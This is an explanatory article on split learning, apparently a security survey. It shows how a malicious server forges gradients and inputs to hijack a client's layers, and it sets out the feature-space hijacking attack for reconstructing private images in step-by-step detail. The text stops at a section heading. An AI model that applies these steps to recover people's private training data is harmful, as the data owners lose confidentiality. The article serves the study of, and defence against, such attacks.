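# How a malicious server can hijack split learning with forged inputs and forged gradients

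## Split learning: who holds which layers and what they exchange

In split learning, a client and a server each hold part of one neural network and train it together by exchanging intermediate results, while the client keeps its data. A malicious server can feed forged inputs to the client's last layers, discard the gradient they return, and send a forged gradient to the client's first layers. The first layers then learn the server's task instead of the agreed one.

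Split learning comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* (Gupta and Raskar, 2018) proposed it for organisations, such as hospitals and financial firms, that have too few labelled examples and too little computing power to train a large network alone, and that can't pool their records because of confidentiality duties. The method cuts the network and leaves only the first piece with whoever owns the data.

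### Activations, loss and gradients

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its own adjustable weights, and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. Each training step runs a batch of examples through the network and measures how far the output is from the correct answers (the labels) as a single number, the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to a quantity is how fast the loss changes as that quantity changes. For example, if raising one activation by 0.01 raises the loss by 0.02, the gradient for that activation is about 2. Training then moves every weight a small step against its gradient: θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ, where θ is the weights, L is the loss and η is the step size.

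Back-propagation, the standard way to compute these gradients, works from the last layer to the first. Each layer receives the gradient of the loss with respect to its output and multiplies it by its own derivatives. Lecturers at Stanford's neural network course CS231n call these two factors the upstream gradient and the local gradient. The results are the gradients with respect to the layer's weights and its input, and the layer passes the input gradient to the layer before it.

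A layer needs only one array of numbers from the later layers to update its weights. The labels, the loss formula and the later layers' weights affect the update only through that array. This is why two parties can split a network between them, and also why the attack works.

### When the client shares its labels

In the simplest arrangement, the client holds the first layers, f, and the server holds the rest, s, so the whole network is F(x) = s(f(x)). The client's last layer is the cut layer, and its activations are called smashed data. One round of label-sharing split learning runs as follows.

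1. The client runs a batch of private data x through its layers and sends the smashed data z = f(x) to the server, together with the labels y.
2. The server computes the prediction s(z) and the loss L.
3. The server back-propagates through s, updates the weights of s, and sends the client the gradient g = ∂L/∂z.
4. The client carries on the back-propagation from g through f and updates the weights of f.

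By the chain rule, the client's gradient in the last step is g · ∂z/∂θ, where θ now denotes the weights of f. The client can compute ∂z/∂θ itself, but it receives g from the server.

If both sides follow the protocol, splitting the network doesn't change the result, because the same operations happen in the same order. Gupta and Raskar proved this and then tested it on image classification. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a network trained across several parties reached 92.43% accuracy, compared with 92.45% on a single machine. On the much larger ImageNet collection, both figures were 57.1%.

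### When the client keeps its labels

Labels can be as sensitive as the data, for instance when they record who has a disease. Gupta and Raskar therefore also described a label-private version, in which the client keeps the labels and runs the final layers itself. Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018) called this version U-shaped in *Split learning for health*. The client holds the first layers f and the final layers f', the server holds the middle layers s, and the network is F(x) = f'(s(f(x))). Each round takes four messages, compared with two in the simpler version.

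1. The client sends the smashed data z = f(x) to the server, without labels.
2. The server computes u = s(z) and sends u back to the client.
3. The client computes the prediction f'(u) and the loss, using labels that never leave its machine. It updates the weights of f' and sends the server the response gradient r = ∂L/∂u.
4. The server back-propagates from r through s, updates the weights of s, and sends the client g = ∂L/∂z.
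5. The client back-propagates from g through f and updates the weights of f.

Keeping f' on the client doubles the traffic, because activations and gradients each cross the network twice. In some versions f' has no layers and the client only computes the loss. The two arrangements have several names in the literature, including the pairs "vanilla" and "U-shaped", and "label-exposed" and "label-shielded".

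If the client keeps the labels, it also computes the loss, but the first layers still get their only training signal, g, from the server.

### More parties

The network can be split into more than three pieces. Vepakomma and colleagues described a "multi-hop" configuration in which each party trains a few consecutive layers and passes its activations to the next party, with a server at the end. Gradients travel back along the chain. We call such a network a stack and each party's piece a stage. Pipeline-parallel training, which spreads a large model over many machines, has the same layout. Gupta and Raskar suggested using the chain to hide the data owner's identity, much like the anonymity network Tor, because the intermediate parties would see neither the data nor the complete network.

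Several clients can also share one server. In the original scheme they take turns. Each client fetches the current weights of f, either directly from the client that trained last or as an encrypted file from a server, and then trains on its own data. The result matches training on the combined data if the starting weights and the order of examples are the same. The drawback is that only one client trains at a time.

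Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues (2020), in *SplitFed*, removed the queue by borrowing from federated learning, the older method in which every client trains a full copy of the network and a server averages the weight changes. In splitfed learning, all clients run their copies of f at the same time and send their smashed data to a main server, which runs the forward and backward passes for each client and returns to each its own gradient. The clients update their copies of f, and a second machine, the fed server, averages them and sends the average back to every client. The main server can either keep a separate copy of its own layers, s, for each client and average the copies, or go through the clients in random order and update a single s after each. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), who introduced the hijacking attack in *Unleashing the Tiger*, pointed out that splitfed learning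 needs the second machine because a single server doing both jobs would hold both f and s.

### Why anyone does this

The early case for split learning was based on how much computation and bandwidth it required. For 100 clients training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, Vepakomma and colleagues reported 0.1548 teraflops of computation per client, compared with 29.4 for federated learning, or about 190 times less. Whether split learning also used less bandwidth depended on the number of clients. In a test with a different network, it used 6 gigabytes per client with 100 clients, compared with 3 for federated learning, but with 500 clients it used 1.2 gigabytes, compared with 2.4.

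The other attraction is that raw data stays with its owner, though the early argument that this protects the data was weaker. Gupta and Raskar argued that the server could not decode the smashed data without the client's weights, and could not find those weights because a fully connected layer of N neurons has N! possible orderings. They calculated that trying every ordering of 4,096 neurons, at one per second, would take longer than the age of the universe. But this count applies only to an attacker searching for weights that someone else has fixed, and a server doesn't need to search for weights that its own gradients shape during training.

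Much of the new work in 2025 and 2026 concerns large language models. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical user as a small or medium-sized company that wants to adapt a model with billions of parameters to its own documents, cannot fit the model on its own hardware, and hesitates to upload the documents to a cloud provider. In other cases, the model's owner refuses to hand over the weights. Work on other applications also continues, such as *USPLIT-VQA* (2026), which uses the label-private arrangement to answer questions about images.

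The label-private arrangement is almost necessary for language models. They learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), so the label at each position is the token that follows, y(t) = x(t+1), and a client that sends its labels also sends its text. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the client the first few and last few blocks of the model and leaves the middle to the server. Only the client's blocks are trained, but the gradient for the first blocks still has to pass back through the server's frozen layers.

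### What the server knows, and what it may do

The server holds its own layers, and in every round it receives the smashed data and either the labels or the response gradient. It has no access to the private data or the client's weights, and it cannot run an input of its choice through f and look at the output.

Papers differ on whether the server knows the architecture of f (how many layers, of what kind and size). In Gupta and Raskar's original design, the server chooses it. Pasquini and colleagues assume that the clients choose it and tell the server only what it needs to do its part, and that the server doesn't know the task. In *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023), Zhu, Luo and colleagues first assume that the server knows the architecture, then that it knows only the dimensions of the input and output. Both Pasquini's and Zhu and Luo's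 teams give the attacker one resource from outside the protocol, a set of public data of the same kind as the client's, such as other faces if the clients train on faces.

With language models, f is harder to keep secret because the client's layers usually start as layers of a pre-trained model that the server also has. *Gradient Mirage* (Miao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the server knows the pre-trained weights of the client's final layers but not the fine-tuned ones. Jin and colleagues go further and assume that it knows the client's current weights at every step. The hijacking attack needs much less knowledge, and even the server in Pasquini and colleagues' threat model, which knows the least of these servers, can carry it out.

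The more important distinction is whether the server follows the protocol. An honest-but-curious server follows it and studies what it receives. *LightSplit* (2026), a scheme for shrinking the smashed data before the client sends it, assumes this kind of server, as do both of the 2026 language-model papers just mentioned. A malicious server departs from the protocol. Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, draw the same line between passive and active attacks, and note that passive attacks are harder to detect while active ones give the attacker more control. Training hijacking, which replaces the agreed training objective with the attacker's own, requires a malicious server. Zhu and colleagues consider that too strong an assumption because a client can easily detect the tampering, but their objection doesn't dispute that the protocol lets the server tamper.

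The protocol allows forgery because the client cannot see how the server computed what it sends. *Verifiable Split Learning via zk-SNARKs* (Alaa, González Ferreiro and colleagues, 2025) states that the client "must trust" the server's forward pass, loss and gradients, since standard split learning includes no means of checking them. The client's first layers receive an array of numbers with the same shape as z, and any array of that shape will go through back-propagation without an error message.

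A client that keeps its labels computes the loss and the response gradient r itself, but it still cannot check the gradient g that the server returns. An honest server would return g = r · ∂u/∂z. The client knows r and z, but ∂u/∂z depends on the weights of s, which only the server holds. For the same reason, the client cannot tell whether the u it received was s(z) or something the server made up.

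Testing the finished model does little to help the client detect a cheating server, either. A client in federated learning has the whole network and can measure its accuracy at any time. In split learning, Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021) observed in *SplitGuard*, a cheating server can train a legitimate model on the side from the client's smashed data and use it whenever the client asks for an accuracy test.

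## How a forged gradient sets what the client's layers learn

A client that cannot check the gradient g applies it anyway. Writing out the client's full update rule shows how a forged g changes the first layers.

### The client's half of the chain rule

Suppose the first layers have n trainable weights, θ, and produce m activations, z = f(x). The Jacobian of f, written J, is a table with m rows and n columns. The entry in row i and column j is ∂zᵢ/∂θⱼ, which is how fast activation i changes as weight j changes. The client's training step is

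θ ← θ − η · Jᵀg

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. For each weight, the client multiplies every entry of g by that weight's effect on the matching activation, then adds up the results.

In an honest round g is ∂L/∂z, and the chain rule makes Jᵀg equal to ∂L/∂θ, the gradient of the agreed loss. Now let the server choose some other function of the smashed data, M(z), and send g = ∂M/∂z. By the same chain rule, Jᵀg is ∂M/∂θ, and the client's step becomes

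θ ← θ − η · ∂M/∂θ

This is an ordinary gradient descent step on M, and it does not depend on the agreed loss L. If the step size η is small, the step lowers M by about η‖Jᵀg‖².

The derivation does not require g to come from L. Textbooks on automatic differentiation (the software technique behind back-propagation) define the operation for any vector. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) calls it the vector-Jacobian product. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) introduces it for the gradient of a loss and then extends it to "any output direction". In practice, the client passes g as an argument to a library function such as PyTorch's *torch.autograd.backward*. The documentation describes that argument as "usually" a gradient, and the function cannot determine which loss it came from.

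Like clients in split learning, workers in current frameworks for training large models across many independent machines exchange activations and gradients "without verification", according to *SENTINEL* (2026), which proposes a scheme for checking such training.

Every vector g is the gradient of some function, such as M(z) = g · z. A server that sent random vectors would therefore still make the client descend a loss, but the loss would change each round and the weights would move in no consistent direction. To control what the client's layers learn, the server has to keep to one objective, or at least change it slowly. The objective can be complicated. In the feature-space hijacking attack, for example, it comes from a second neural network, which the server trains to tell the client's activations from the server's own.

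### Why the server needs neither the weights nor the architecture

The server computes g using only M, which it chose, and z, which the client just sent. The weights and architecture of f affect the update only through J, which the client computes correctly because it believes it is training the agreed model.

The server doesn't have to predict the effect of a step either. In the next round the client sends smashed data computed with the updated weights, and the server evaluates M again on it. If the last step was too small, the loss is still high and the next gradient reduces it further.

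Knowing the client's architecture helps a little. Pasquini and colleagues assumed that the server knows nothing about f, so they gave the network that defined their target activations a different design from the client's. They noticed that a similar design made the attack significantly faster.

The derivation holds whether or not the server receives the labels. If it does, it can choose a loss M(z, y) that pushes the activations of different classes in different directions. If the client keeps the labels, the server can only use losses that depend on z alone, but the client performs gradient descent on them in the same way.

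### A network with one weight

Suppose the client's first layers are a single weight, f(x) = wx, and its private data is a single example, x = 2. The weight starts at w = 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The client sends z = f(2) = 2.

If the agreed loss is ½(z − 3)², an honest server returns g = z − 3 = −1. The client multiplies this by the Jacobian, ∂z/∂w = x = 2, to get −2, and moves the weight to 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2. Over many rounds, w tends to 1.5, where z = 3 and the loss is zero.

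To push the activation to 4, a malicious server uses the loss ½(z − 4)² and returns g = −2. The client computes the weight's gradient as 2 × (−2) = −4 and moves the weight to 1.4. Over many rounds, the weight approaches 2.

| Round | Honest g | w after an honest round | Forged g | w after a forged round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1.2 | −2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 1.32 | −1.2 | 1.64 |
| 3 | −0.36 | 1.392 | −0.72 | 1.784 |
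| 10 | −0.01 | 1.497 | −0.02 | 1.994 |

In both cases, the client runs the same code and the gradients shrink by the same factor of 0.6 per round, as they should when training is going well. The server sent the difference between the 2 it saw and the 4 it was aiming for, without ever learning x or w.

For a client with one linear layer and many examples, Semenov, Pichugin and colleagues (2024), in *Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection*, worked out where a series of fake gradients leads. Write the private data as a matrix X with one example per row, the weights as W, and the activations as H = XW. If the client trains on all its data in every round, then after k rounds of fake gradients G₁, …, Gₖ the activations are

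H = XW₁ − η · XXᵀ · (G₁ + … + Gₖ)

where W₁ is the starting weights. Only the sum of what the server sent matters. The one-weight network is the smallest case: XXᵀ is 4, the first two forged gradients add up to −3.2, and the activation after two rounds is 2 + 0.1 × 4 × 3.2 = 3.28, which is 2 × 1.64.

When there are several examples, the entries of XXᵀ are the inner products between pairs of them, which measure how similar the two examples are. A gradient meant for one example therefore also changes the activations of every example that resembles it, and this effect depends on data that the server can't see.

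### Step size and the choice of optimiser

The client sets the learning rate η, but under plain gradient descent the server can override it by scaling the gradient g, because doubling g has the same effect as doubling η. In the one-weight network, a server that sent −5 instead of −2 would bring w to 2 in a single round. The server could work out the −5 from the client's response. After it sent −2, the activation rose by 0.8, or 0.4 per unit of gradient, so a rise of 2 takes a gradient of −5. If the server multiplied every gradient by more than 5, each step would overshoot by more than the last and the weight would diverge.

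Most networks are trained with something more elaborate than plain gradient descent. The common optimiser Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Multiplying everything the server sends by ten then changes very little, and Semenov and colleagues' formula is no longer exact, because it holds only for optimisers whose steps are linear in the gradients. The hijacking still works with Adam, which the clients in Pasquini and colleagues' experiments used. Adam then minimises the server's loss instead of the agreed one. Scaling still matters if the client adds its own penalty during training, because it changes the balance between that penalty and the server's loss.

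### What the server cannot make the client learn

A malicious server sets the objective that the client's layers are trained on, but the result also depends on the client's data, architecture and starting weights. Pasquini and colleagues wrote that an attacker can make f converge to "an arbitrary target function", and *SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023), a paper on detecting hijacking, describes what a client learns as "fully determined by the server". Both statements are right about the objective but too strong about the result.

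The server can change the client's weights only through J. If a weight has no effect on the activations for the current batch, its column in J is zero and no gradient the server sends will change it. Suppose the one-weight client applied the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and its weight started at −1. Then f(2) = max(0, −2) = 0, and a small change in w would leave the output at 0, so no number the server sent would change w. Real layers have many weights and process many examples, so a complete blockage is unlikely, but a partial one is normal.

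The server is also limited to training f on examples that the client supplies, towards goals that it can express in terms of z. Pasquini and colleagues would ideally have made f(x) match their own network's output on the same x, but they couldn't compute that loss without knowing x. Instead, they made the distributions of the two networks' activations similar.

Capacity is a harder limit. If the one-weight client has a second example, x = 1, and the server's target activations are 4 on the first example and 5 on the second, no single weight can produce both. Gradient descent on the sum of the two squared errors ends at w = 2.6, which gives activations of 5.2 and 2.6. Architecture imposes the same kind of limit on real networks. If f is a single convolutional layer in which each activation depends on a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, no gradient can make an activation respond to pixels outside its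 patch.

Even when f could represent what the server wants, training may not find it. Erdoğan and colleagues noted in *SplitGuard* that gradient methods don't guarantee the best solution for a neural network, and this applies to an attacker's loss as well as an honest one. Semenov and colleagues seem to have seen such a failure when they ran the feature-space hijacking attack on two sets of small greyscale images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. The server recovered the images when the client used a residual convolutional network. When the client instead used a network of dense layers, in which every output depends on every input, the attack failed completely with every design they tried for the attacker's networks.

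The attacker's own networks were equally good at encoding and decoding public images in both cases, so the problem was in steering f. The dense client mapped images of all classes to a few clusters of activations, which corresponded to only a few of the original classes. Lack of capacity seems an unlikely explanation, because a dense layer is more flexible than a convolutional one. It may have been too flexible, because the loss only compares activations as a whole and a flexible layer can satisfy it in many ways, most of them useless to the attacker. The evidence is limited to two simple datasets and one attack. The forged gradients still trained the client on the server's loss, but this training did not produce the result the server wanted.

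The server can influence only the weights that the client trains, because the client leaves frozen weights out of the update. A client that froze all of f would discard g. A frozen layer at the cut also limits what the server can send. In *LightSplit*, the client multiplies 4,096 activations by a fixed matrix that reduces them to as few as 128 numbers, so the returned gradient has 128 entries too. The server can still choose any loss on those 128 numbers, and the client will update the trainable layers before the matrix to reduce that loss.

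### Who decides when training stops

Steering takes many rounds, so it matters who decides how many to run. A common method is early stopping, in which the trainer sets some examples aside, periodically measures the model's error on them (the validation error), and stops when it no longer improves.

A client that shares its labels cannot measure this error alone, because the predictions come from layers on the server, so it has to rely on the error the server reports. Pasquini and colleagues pointed out that a malicious server can therefore keep training going for as long as it needs by reporting suitable errors. The server could report a slowly falling error to keep the client training. Once the server has what it wants, it can report that the error has levelled off, and the client will stop.

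In experiments, the attack needed about 1,000 rounds to reconstruct handwritten digits and clothing adequately, about 2,000 for characters from many alphabets, and about 3,000 for photographs of faces. Giving the client more layers mainly changed how quickly the attack converged and had little effect on the final quality of the reconstructions. A defence that only slows the attack therefore protects the client less than it seems to if the server also controls how long training runs.

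The client can take back some of this control by fixing the number of rounds in advance, but a reasonable number for honest training may be enough for the attacker. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which make 782 batches of 64. Four passes over them take more than 3,000 rounds, and *LightSplit*'s estimate of network traffic is based on a hundred passes.

A client that keeps its labels is better placed because it computes the validation error itself. But it does so from activations that the server sends, so a server that wants to prolong training has to forge those activations as well.

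## Reconstructing private data: the feature-space hijacking attack

A server that can steer the client's first layers can make them produce activations that are easy to turn back into the private data. Pasquini and colleagues demonstrated this with the feature-space hijacking attack (FSHA), released in 2020 and presented at the computer security conference CCS in 2021. A network's feature space is the space in which its activations lie. The server builds one that it can decode, then uses forged gradients to move the client's activations into it.

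### Autoencoders and adversarial training

An autoencoder is a pair of networks that learn to copy their input. The encoder turns an image into an array of activations, and the decoder turns the activations back into an image. The training loss is the difference between the copy and the original, so the images need no labels.

The server can decode the output of the attacker's encoder, so to decode the smashed data it has to make the client's layers, f, behave like that encoder. It can't compare the two networks' outputs on a private image, so it tests whether a batch of the client's activations looks like a batch of the encoder's.

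Another neural network makes this comparison. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, a 2014 method for producing realistic images. A discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, while a generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. In FSHA, the client's first layers act as the generator, and the encoder's activations serve as the real images.

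"Adversarial training" can also mean training on inputs designed to mislead a model. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) explains FSHA in those terms, but the attack uses no such inputs.

### The server's three networks

The server trains three networks, using the smashed data and a set of unlabelled public images, x_pub. The first two form the autoencoder. The pilot encoder P maps a public image to an array of the same shape as the client's smashed data, and the decoder P⁻¹ maps the array back to an image. Together they minimise

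L_P = d(P⁻¹(P(x_pub)), x_pub)

where d is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between pixel values.

The discriminator D takes an array of activations and outputs the probability that it came from the pilot encoder. It minimises

L_D = log(1 − D(P(x_pub))) + log D(f(x))

where x is the client's private batch. The first term falls as D gives higher probabilities to the pilot encoder's activations. The second falls as D gives lower probabilities to the client's.

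D takes the place of s, the layers that the server is supposed to run. The client's layers receive the gradient of a third loss,

L_f = log(1 − D(f(x)))

which falls as D mistakes the client's activations for the pilot encoder's. If D gives them a probability of 0.1, L_f is −0.11. At 0.5 it is −0.69, and at 0.9 it is −2.3.

### One round of the attack

1. The client runs a batch of private images x through its layers and sends the smashed data z = f(x).
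2. The server draws a batch of public images, runs them through P and P⁻¹, and updates both networks to lower L_P.
3. The server runs the pilot encoder's activations and the client's through D, and updates D to lower L_D.
4. The server computes L_f from D(z), back-propagates through D without changing its weights, and sends the client the forged gradient g = ∂L_f/∂z.
5. The client back-propagates from g through f and updates its weights.

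After enough rounds, the server runs the smashed data through its decoder:

x̃ = P⁻¹(f(x))

The result x̃ approximates the private image x, because f now produces roughly what P would have produced.

In this version, the pilot encoder and the client train at the same time, so the client's target changes during the attack. Erdoğan and colleagues describe a version in which the server finishes training the autoencoder before the client starts. That should also work, because the server needs only the shape of z from the client to train the autoencoder.

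The decoder works poorly on smashed data from the first rounds, when f's outputs do not yet match the pilot encoder's feature space. This rarely protects those images, because training usually goes through the data many times and the server can recover them on a later pass. If there are several clients, the server can also tell whose image it has recovered, since each client's smashed data arrives separately. Pasquini and colleagues suggested that splitfed learning might even help the attacker, because the server receives more activations per round for training the discriminator.

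None of the three losses uses the labels or the agreed task, so the attack also works when the client keeps its labels, provided the server sends something to the client's final layers.

### The Wasserstein loss

The logarithmic losses give a poor training signal early in the attack. The discriminator computes a score a and converts it to a probability, D = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). The gradient of L_f with respect to a is −D(z). At the start, the discriminator easily tells the client's activations from the pilot encoder's, so D(z) and the gradient are both close to zero. Within a batch, the activations that look least like the pilot encoder's get the smallest corrections. The client's Adam optimiser can enlarge the whole update, but it can't correct the imbalance between examples.

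In their experiments, Pasquini and colleagues used the Wasserstein loss instead, in which the discriminator outputs an unlimited score and never converts it to a probability. In the usual form of this method, the losses are

L_D = mean D(f(x)) − mean D(P(x_pub)) + λ · (‖∇D‖ − 1)²

L_f = −mean D(f(x))

The last term of L_D, the gradient penalty, keeps the slope of D with respect to its input close to 1, so activations far from the target still get a useful gradient. Pasquini and colleagues set the weight λ to 500 and reported that the combination made the attack much more stable and sped up the client's convergence.

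### Why the decoder usually returns the right image

The discriminator compares the two sets of activations as groups, not image by image, so in principle f and P could disagree on every image.

Suppose the one-weight client from earlier, f(x) = wx, takes a one-pixel image whose brightness x runs from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and the pilot encoder leaves x unchanged, P(x) = x. If dark and light pixels are equally common, the client's activations have the same distribution as the pilot encoder's whether w is 1 or −1, so no discriminator can tell the two sets of activations apart. But when w = −1, the decoder returns a photographic negative, and a client that started at w = −0.5 would end up at this value.

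Now suppose 70% of the pixels are dark. With w = −1, 70% of the client's activations are positive, while 70% of the pilot encoder's are negative. The discriminator can detect the difference and push w towards 1. Real images are asymmetric in many ways, so most wrong mappings would change the distribution of activations.

The client's architecture probably also helps the attack. A convolutional layer applies the same weights to every patch of the image, and each activation depends mainly on nearby pixels, so f cannot easily rearrange the picture. Dense layers don't have this restriction, which may be why the attack failed on them in Semenov and colleagues' tests.

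Pasquini and colleagues also made the target easy to imitate. They kept the pilot encoder shallow, and in the architectures they published, it has no non-linear functions between its layers, so P is a linear function of the image. They made the discriminator deeper than the other networks so that it would detect small differences between the two feature spaces.

### Results on four sets of images

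Pasquini and colleagues ran the attack on four datasets. For each one, they gave the client the training images and the attacker the validation images as public data. The attacker therefore had different images from the same source as the client's, which is close to the best case for the attack.

| Dataset | Images | Size in pixels | Rounds to an adequate reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 32 × 32 | About 1,000 |
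| Fashion-MNIST | Clothing, shoes and bags | 32 × 32 | About 1,000 |
| Omniglot | Characters from many alphabets | 32 × 32 | About 2,000 |
| CelebA | Faces of celebrities | 64 × 64 | About 3,000 |

The decoder returned close copies of individual images, including faces. Omniglot tested how well the attack generalises, because it has 1,623 different characters and only a few examples of each.

In *Feature Space Hijacking Attacks against Differentially Private Split Learning*, Gawron and Stubbings (2022) reproduced the MNIST result with the original code. They ran 10,000 rounds with batches of 64 images on a rented machine with one NVIDIA T4 graphics card, so the attack does not need unusual computing power. At that batch size, the round counts in the table amount to little more than one pass through the training images of MNIST (60,000) or CelebA (162,770).

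These round counts depend on settings that a real attacker would not fully control. Pasquini and colleagues set the client's learning rate to 0.00001, a hundredth of Adam's usual default. In a real deployment the client would choose the rate, so the attack might take more or fewer rounds.

### Deeper client networks

Some early work on split learning recommended giving the client more layers, on the theory that more complex transformations would be harder to reverse. Pasquini and colleagues tested this by cutting the client's network at four depths. The shallowest version had one convolutional layer and one residual block (a pair of convolutional layers with a shortcut around them). The deepest had one convolutional layer and four residual blocks, for a total of nine convolutional layers.

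Extra layers slowed the attack but barely changed the final error, probably because layers protect data only if they learn to discard information. A network that learns to recognise smiles can discard the background of a photograph, but a hijacked network learns to keep whatever the decoder needs to reconstruct the image.

The output of the client's layers was also large enough to hold that information. Even the deepest version sent the server 4,096 activations for a 32 × 32 colour image, which is 3,072 numbers, and 16,384 activations for a CelebA face, which is 12,288 numbers.

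Zhu and colleagues criticised this and other early tests for using client networks that were too wide for their inputs and too shallow. They ran FSHA on ResNet-20, a standard network for small photographs, with CIFAR-10 as the private data. The client held the first 15 of the 20 layers, with 16 to 64 filters per layer, compared with 64 to 256 in the original experiments. FSHA worked in their comparison and gave the best-looking images of the three attacks shown, although their introduction lists it among the attacks that fail in such settings.

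That test is better evidence against the objection about depth than the one about width, because ResNet-20 at this cut also sends 4,096 activations per image, as many as the deepest network in the original experiments. Much narrower cuts, such as the 128 numbers per image in *LightSplit*, have been studied less.

### How similar the public data has to be

The public data determines what the decoder can reconstruct and where the discriminator pushes the client's activations. Erdoğan and colleagues noted that the server cannot launch the attack without any data similar to the client's private data. The more practical question is how much worse the reconstructions get when the public data is only roughly similar.

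Pasquini and colleagues first attacked CelebA using another face dataset, UTKFace, as the public data. UTKFace covers ages from 0 to 116 and several ethnic groups, while CelebA contains mostly white people from a narrower range of ages. This mismatch barely affected the reconstruction error. The results were almost identical when they swapped the two datasets, although this is harder because the attacker's images are then less varied than the client's. The attack recovered infants and black-and-white photographs, neither of which appears in CelebA.

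They tried two wider mismatches:

- **Everyday photographs.** The client held TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories of object, and the attacker held STL-10, which has six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. The attacker had no examples of about 95% of the client's categories. After 2,000 rounds the reconstructions had altered colours and missing details but were still recognisable.
- **Skin lesions.** The client held the 10,015 medical images of HAM10000, which come from several populations and types of equipment. The attacker held only the 900 less varied images of ISIC-2016. The attack again recovered the private images.

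In a more controlled test, Pasquini and colleagues ran ten attacks on MNIST for 15,000 rounds each, deleting a different digit from the public data each time while the client kept all ten. The error on the missing digit was usually only slightly higher than on the others. It was clearly higher for zero, though the reconstructed zeros were still legible. Pasquini and colleagues suggested that a zero is harder to describe with features learned from the other digits.

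Gawron and Stubbings ran a similar test on Fashion-MNIST. They first removed T-shirts and tops from the public data. The attack still recovered most of the shapes, but the public data included other garments that look much the same. They then removed bags, the class least like the rest, and the attack reconstructed some of the client's bags as shoes.

Distribution matching allows this failure. If the public data contains no bags, the pilot encoder never produces activations for bags, so the discriminator can recognise a bag's activations as the client's. The forged gradient then pushes them towards activations that the pilot encoder produces for something else. If f matched the pilot encoder's distribution perfectly, every bag would decode as another item. The attack reconstructs digits missing from the public data well partly because the match is imperfect, and partly because f has to treat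 similar strokes similarly whichever digit they appear in.

An attacker whose public data only roughly resembles the client's private data can still recover a great deal of it, but a sharp reconstruction may be wrong. If the server recovers a clear image of a shoe, it has no direct way to check whether the client's image was really a bag.

### Later versions and passive rivals

Researchers have since repeated the attack on other images and networks. Erdoğan and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the two MNIST sets, and found that the colour photographs took longer to reconstruct. In *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024), FSHA captured fine detail in CIFAR-10 photographs but noticeably shifted the colours of some.

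Liu and colleagues describe two attacks that build on FSHA. In the first, SIA, the server also trains a model for the agreed task and uses it to supervise the client's layers. The client then learns features that serve both the task and the attack, which makes the hijacking less conspicuous. The second, SplitSpy, sends forged gradients for only some of the examples to evade detection.

The attack's advantage over passive methods has shrunk. FORA, introduced in *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, and SDAR, by Zhu and colleagues, both reverse the matching. The server leaves the client's training alone and trains its own encoder to imitate the client's activations, again using a discriminator to compare the two. It then trains a decoder on the imitation encoder's outputs and uses it to reconstruct the private inputs from the client's activations. On CIFAR-10, FORA's reconstructions were almost the same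 as FSHA's. SDAR's looked slightly worse in the 15-layer test, with an MSE below 0.025 on pixel values between 0 and 1.

Hijacking also has a drawback for a server that needs to deliver a working model. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, the loss on the agreed task fell much more slowly under FSHA than under SDAR. If the goal is only to recover images from a network like these, the server may gain little by departing from the protocol. A stronger reason to hijack is that the server can choose what the activations reveal, such as a single attribute of each person.

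### Larger models and data other than images

Pasquini and colleagues described the attack as independent of the type of data, but they tested it only on images. Their largest client network had fewer than two million weights, and no image was larger than 64 × 64 pixels. Published tests on much larger models, or on text, sound or medical records, appear to be rare.

The gap is most noticeable for language models. The 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues does not mark FSHA, SIA or SplitSpy as designed for language models or tested on them, though it treats the ideas behind such attacks as transferable in theory.

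Recent experiments on text have used passive servers, which observe traffic without altering it. In *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (2026), the attacker observed the traffic of a GPT-2 model split after its third or sixth layer. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) studies how to reconstruct prompts during inference, when there are no gradients to forge.

One reason for this focus is that clients may notice hijacking. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) rates FSHA as powerful but easier to detect than passive attacks. *LightSplit* excludes FSHA for the same reason and treats passive reconstruction as the main practical threat.

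Another likely reason is that the server often doesn't need to hijack a language model. FSHA is designed for a server that has no copy of f on which to train a decoder. If f comes from a public pre-trained model, the server already has a close copy. One of the attacks on GPT-2 used such a public copy, and the server in *What Does the Server See?* has the client's exact weights.

It is therefore unclear how well FSHA would work on text. The forged gradient would still train whatever weights the client updates, but many clients fine-tune only a small part of their layers, so the server could influence fewer weights. The matching step worked on convolutional networks but failed on dense ones, so its success with images is weak evidence that it would work on the transformer layers in a language model.

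## When the client keeps its labels: forged inputs and the discarded response

In label-private split learning, the client computes the loss itself, but the server can still replace the agreed task with its own. The client's first layers, f, learn only from the gradient the server sends them, and the server can feed made-up activations to the final layers, f'.

### One hijacked round

Pasquini and colleagues describe this version of the attack in a few sentences. Message by message, it runs as follows.

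1. The client sends the smashed data z = f(x) to the server, without labels.
2. The server sends back a forged input u, an array of the shape that f' expects.
3. The client computes the prediction f'(u) and the loss L, using its private labels. It updates the weights of f' and sends the server the response gradient r = ∂L/∂u.
4. The server does not back-propagate r to the client. It evaluates its own objective M on z (in FSHA, the discriminator's loss) and sends the forged gradient g = ∂M/∂z.
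5. The client back-propagates from g through f and updates its weights.

The messages have the same order and shapes as in an honest round. The server could compute g as soon as z arrives, because g does not depend on r.

### Why computing the loss does not protect the first layers

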